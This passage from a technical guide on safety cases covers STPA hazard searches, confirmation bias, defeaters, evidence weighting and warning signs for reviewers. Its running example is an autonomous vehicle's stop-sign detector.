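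This estimate assumes the teams miss different things. Two teams of automotive engineers from the same company may both forget road workers, and a high overlap between their results would then be falsely reassuring. The second team should therefore include people with other experience, such as a driving instructor or someone who maintains road signs. The exercise would also measure how much STPA results vary between analysts, which the Stuttgart experiment could not do.

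Field data can reveal scenarios that neither team imagined. Suppose the fleet has logged 500 near misses, and ten of the causes have each appeared only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next near miss has a cause not yet in the log is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. The estimate covers only events that the fleet can detect, which leaves out most missed signs at empty junctions.

The safety case should report these searches and what they found. A reviewer can check a claim such as "three searches found six new scenarios, and the last found none", but not "all hazards have been identified".

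### Leveson's objections to safety cases

Leveson, who developed STPA, is also one of the best-known critics of safety cases. Hawkins summarises her main objections, which are similar to those of the Nimrod inquiry:

- People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias.
- A team may write the safety case after finishing the system, when it is too late to influence the design.
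- The work can become an exercise in producing a document.

Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 is evidence both for and against relying on safety cases. Haddon-Cave's inquiry called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but also concluded that one prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

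Basing the argument on STPA partly answers the objection about bias, because analysts who fill in 24 outline scenarios for the brake command must describe 24 ways the vehicle could fail. But the team then turns each scenario into a claim that the danger is under control, and bias can return when they choose the evidence, for example by surveying half-covered signs only in winter.

STPA also makes it easier to start the safety analysis early, because its first two steps don't need a trained model. Analysts can find out that the vehicle needs a second source of information about signs while there is still time to add one. But a company can also run STPA on a finished vehicle. A reviewer can check whether the analysis was done early enough to affect the design by asking which design decisions it changed, and when.

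STPA probably adds to the paperwork, because it produces long tables that the safety case then turns into long diagrams. Software can make the diagrams easier to draw, but a team can still fill in the tables without much thought, just as it can with a written report.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject the idea that safety cases come only at the end of development. Researchers have recommended since the 1990s that the safety case should grow along with the system. The three are right about the recommended method, but Leveson's criticism also covers practice, and Hawkins himself writes in his 2025 paper that ineffective safety cases are much more common than good ones.

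His remedy is a change in how people write the argument. After adding each level of claims, the developers stop and list the significant ways in which it could be wrong. They then have five possible responses to each challenge, which can be applied to the stop-sign branch like this:

| Response | Challenge | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebut it | Rain may blur the camera's view of half-covered signs | Show that the 299 recordings include enough heavy rain |
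| Change the system or the argument | The map lacks temporary signs | Keep the vehicle away from roadworks |
| Argue for confidence | The list of loss scenarios may be incomplete | Report the second team's results |
| Add an operational argument | The depot may not clean the cameras | Require cleaning records and audits |
| Monitor | Road authorities may introduce a new sign design | Watch for notices and name someone to act on them |

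Independent review comes next and can happen several times during development. Earlier challenges stay on record so that a reviewer can see what the developers considered.

The method should find some problems while they are still easy to fix. Its weakness is that the developers both raise the challenges and decide whether they have answered them. In the insulin pump example, the developers dismiss user modification of the pump as not credible, although they do support this with tests. The argument that the hazard log is complete relies on a rigorous process, qualified people and a review. Competent people following a good process can still miss a hazard, so a second search would be stronger evidence. Hawkins has demonstrated the method only on this simplified pump, and says it still needs trials on complete systems by independent developers.

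### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an inference in a safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require a search for defeaters when building the case, much as designing the system requires a search for hazards. Their later report distinguishes three kinds of defeater.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for half-covered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Fleet vehicles missed seven of the last 100 half-covered signs |
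| Undercutting | The reasoning from evidence to claim | All 299 test signs were behind the same kind of tree |
| Undermining | The evidence | The survey team counted signs from a moving car and missed some |

The first example contradicts the claim that the detector finds at least 99% of half-covered signs. With the other two, the claim may still be true, but the safety case has not established it. The developers can respond to a defeater by showing that it is wrong or by changing the system or the argument. They can also accept some remaining doubt, as long as they record the decision and assess the risk. The case is ready when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision to deploy the system.

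Assurance 2.0 also has a stricter rule for reasoning. Where possible, the claims at one level should guarantee the claim above them. For example, an argument that the vehicle is safe because each listed hazard is under control needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete. In the usual GSN pattern, completeness is only an assumption. If the evidence for completeness falls short, the diagram should mark the gap.

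Evidence has to pass a test as well: would the same result be likely if the claim were false? One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is

weight = (P(result if claim true) − P(result if claim false)) ÷ (P(result if claim true) + P(result if claim false))

The weight of a piece of evidence runs from −1 (strong evidence against the claim) to 1 (strong evidence for it). Suppose a good detector misses 1 half-covered sign in 1,000 and a bad one misses 20. The good detector has a 74% chance of finding 299 half-covered signs in a row and the bad one has a 0.2% chance, so the weight is about 0.99. If the team instead tested 299 signs in clear view, both detectors would almost certainly find them all. The weight would then be close to 0, even though the test report would again show 299 signs and no misses.

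Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, and asking the question informally is often enough. They are also cautious about calculating confidence in a whole safety case, citing a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for doing this, all of which could give implausible results. Adding up the doubts about individual claims still gives a useful upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion. If an argument depends on 24 claims with 1% doubt about each, that limit is 24%. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a long argument in which every step is only "very likely".

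A separate team can further reduce confirmation bias by writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed, because the safety case has to withstand all of them. For the stop-sign vehicle, this team could spend a week looking for streets where the detector fails. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a completely separate team may raise irrelevant doubts, and suggest starting from the existing claims and reversing them.

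Defeaters give a reviewer something specific to check, but a long list doesn't prove that the developers searched honestly, because they can fill it with objections that are easy to answer. The reviewer should look for defeaters that changed the design or the operating domain, and raise a few new ones to see how the developers respond.

### The evidence that safety cases improve safety

The evidence that safety cases work is weak, according to Habli and colleagues, whose judgement carries some weight because they work on safety cases themselves. The main review of the question, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on interviews and published literature, and very little of that literature was systematic. Reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Practitioners often speak well of safety cases, but they could be sincere and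 still be mistaken.

Measuring the benefit of safety cases directly would be very hard because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a type of system has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. Researchers would need roughly 49,000 system-years with safety cases, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups would also have to be alike in every other way that affects accident rates, but companies that write careful safety cases may be careful about everything else too.

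Safety cases may work even though evidence for them is lacking, and Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities have not been tested this way either. They argue for comparing safety cases with something else a company could do with the same money, such as following a detailed standard. Researchers should also study the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help, since these are easier to observe than accidents.

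They sketch such a study for aircraft software. It would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by the aviation software standard DO-178C. Researchers would first measure how well engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional wheel brakes, which engineers already understand well, but reduces incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself, because the technology is new enough that engineers can learn something from the argument.

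If that hypothesis is right, classifiers are a good place to use safety cases, because there are fewer established rules for them. But nobody has shown that it is, and a company shouldn't relax its testing or monitoring just because it has a good argument. Companies could start a cheaper study now. They would record every change to the design, data or operating domain that came from writing the safety case, and outside engineers would judge how many of those changes the hazard analysis alone would have produced.

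### Warning signs for a reviewer

None of these signs proves that a system is unsafe, but each is a reason to ask for more information. If several appear, the reviewer should send the analysis back before reading the rest of the argument.

| Warning sign | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard describes a model error | "Detector misclassifies a stop sign" | The dangerous state of the whole vehicle, and the losses it can lead to |
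| A UCA has no context | "Decision component does not brake" | The situations in which not braking is dangerous |
| The control structure leaves out people | Nobody in the diagram sets the detection threshold | The people who can change, override or withdraw the system |
| The analysis contains text that nobody seems to have checked | A standard that the reviewer cannot find, or "the system should be safe" | The name of the person who accepted each entry |
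| A requirement has no derivation | "95% of frames", with no calculation behind it | The risk budget, and a simulation of the worst model that would pass |
| Evidence does not trace to a loss scenario | A high mean average precision | The scenario that the test addresses, and whether a dangerous model could also pass |
| The number of tests is inflated | 30,000 frames from 700 signs | The number of independent trials, and any earlier versions that failed |
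| The argument multiplies failure rates | A camera and a map each miss 1% of signs, so together they miss 1 in 10,000 | The measured rate at which both fail together |
| The argument assumes that a human check works | "A doctor reviews every alert" | A study of what doctors do with correct, false and missing alerts |
| Nothing changed because of the analysis | Every entry describes a safeguard that already existed | Dated design changes, and the scenarios that led to them |
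| The developers answered every doubt themselves | All defeaters closed on the same day | A countercase or a second team's results |
| An assumption has no owner | "Signs are kept clear of leaves" | Who checks it, how often, and what they must do if it is false |
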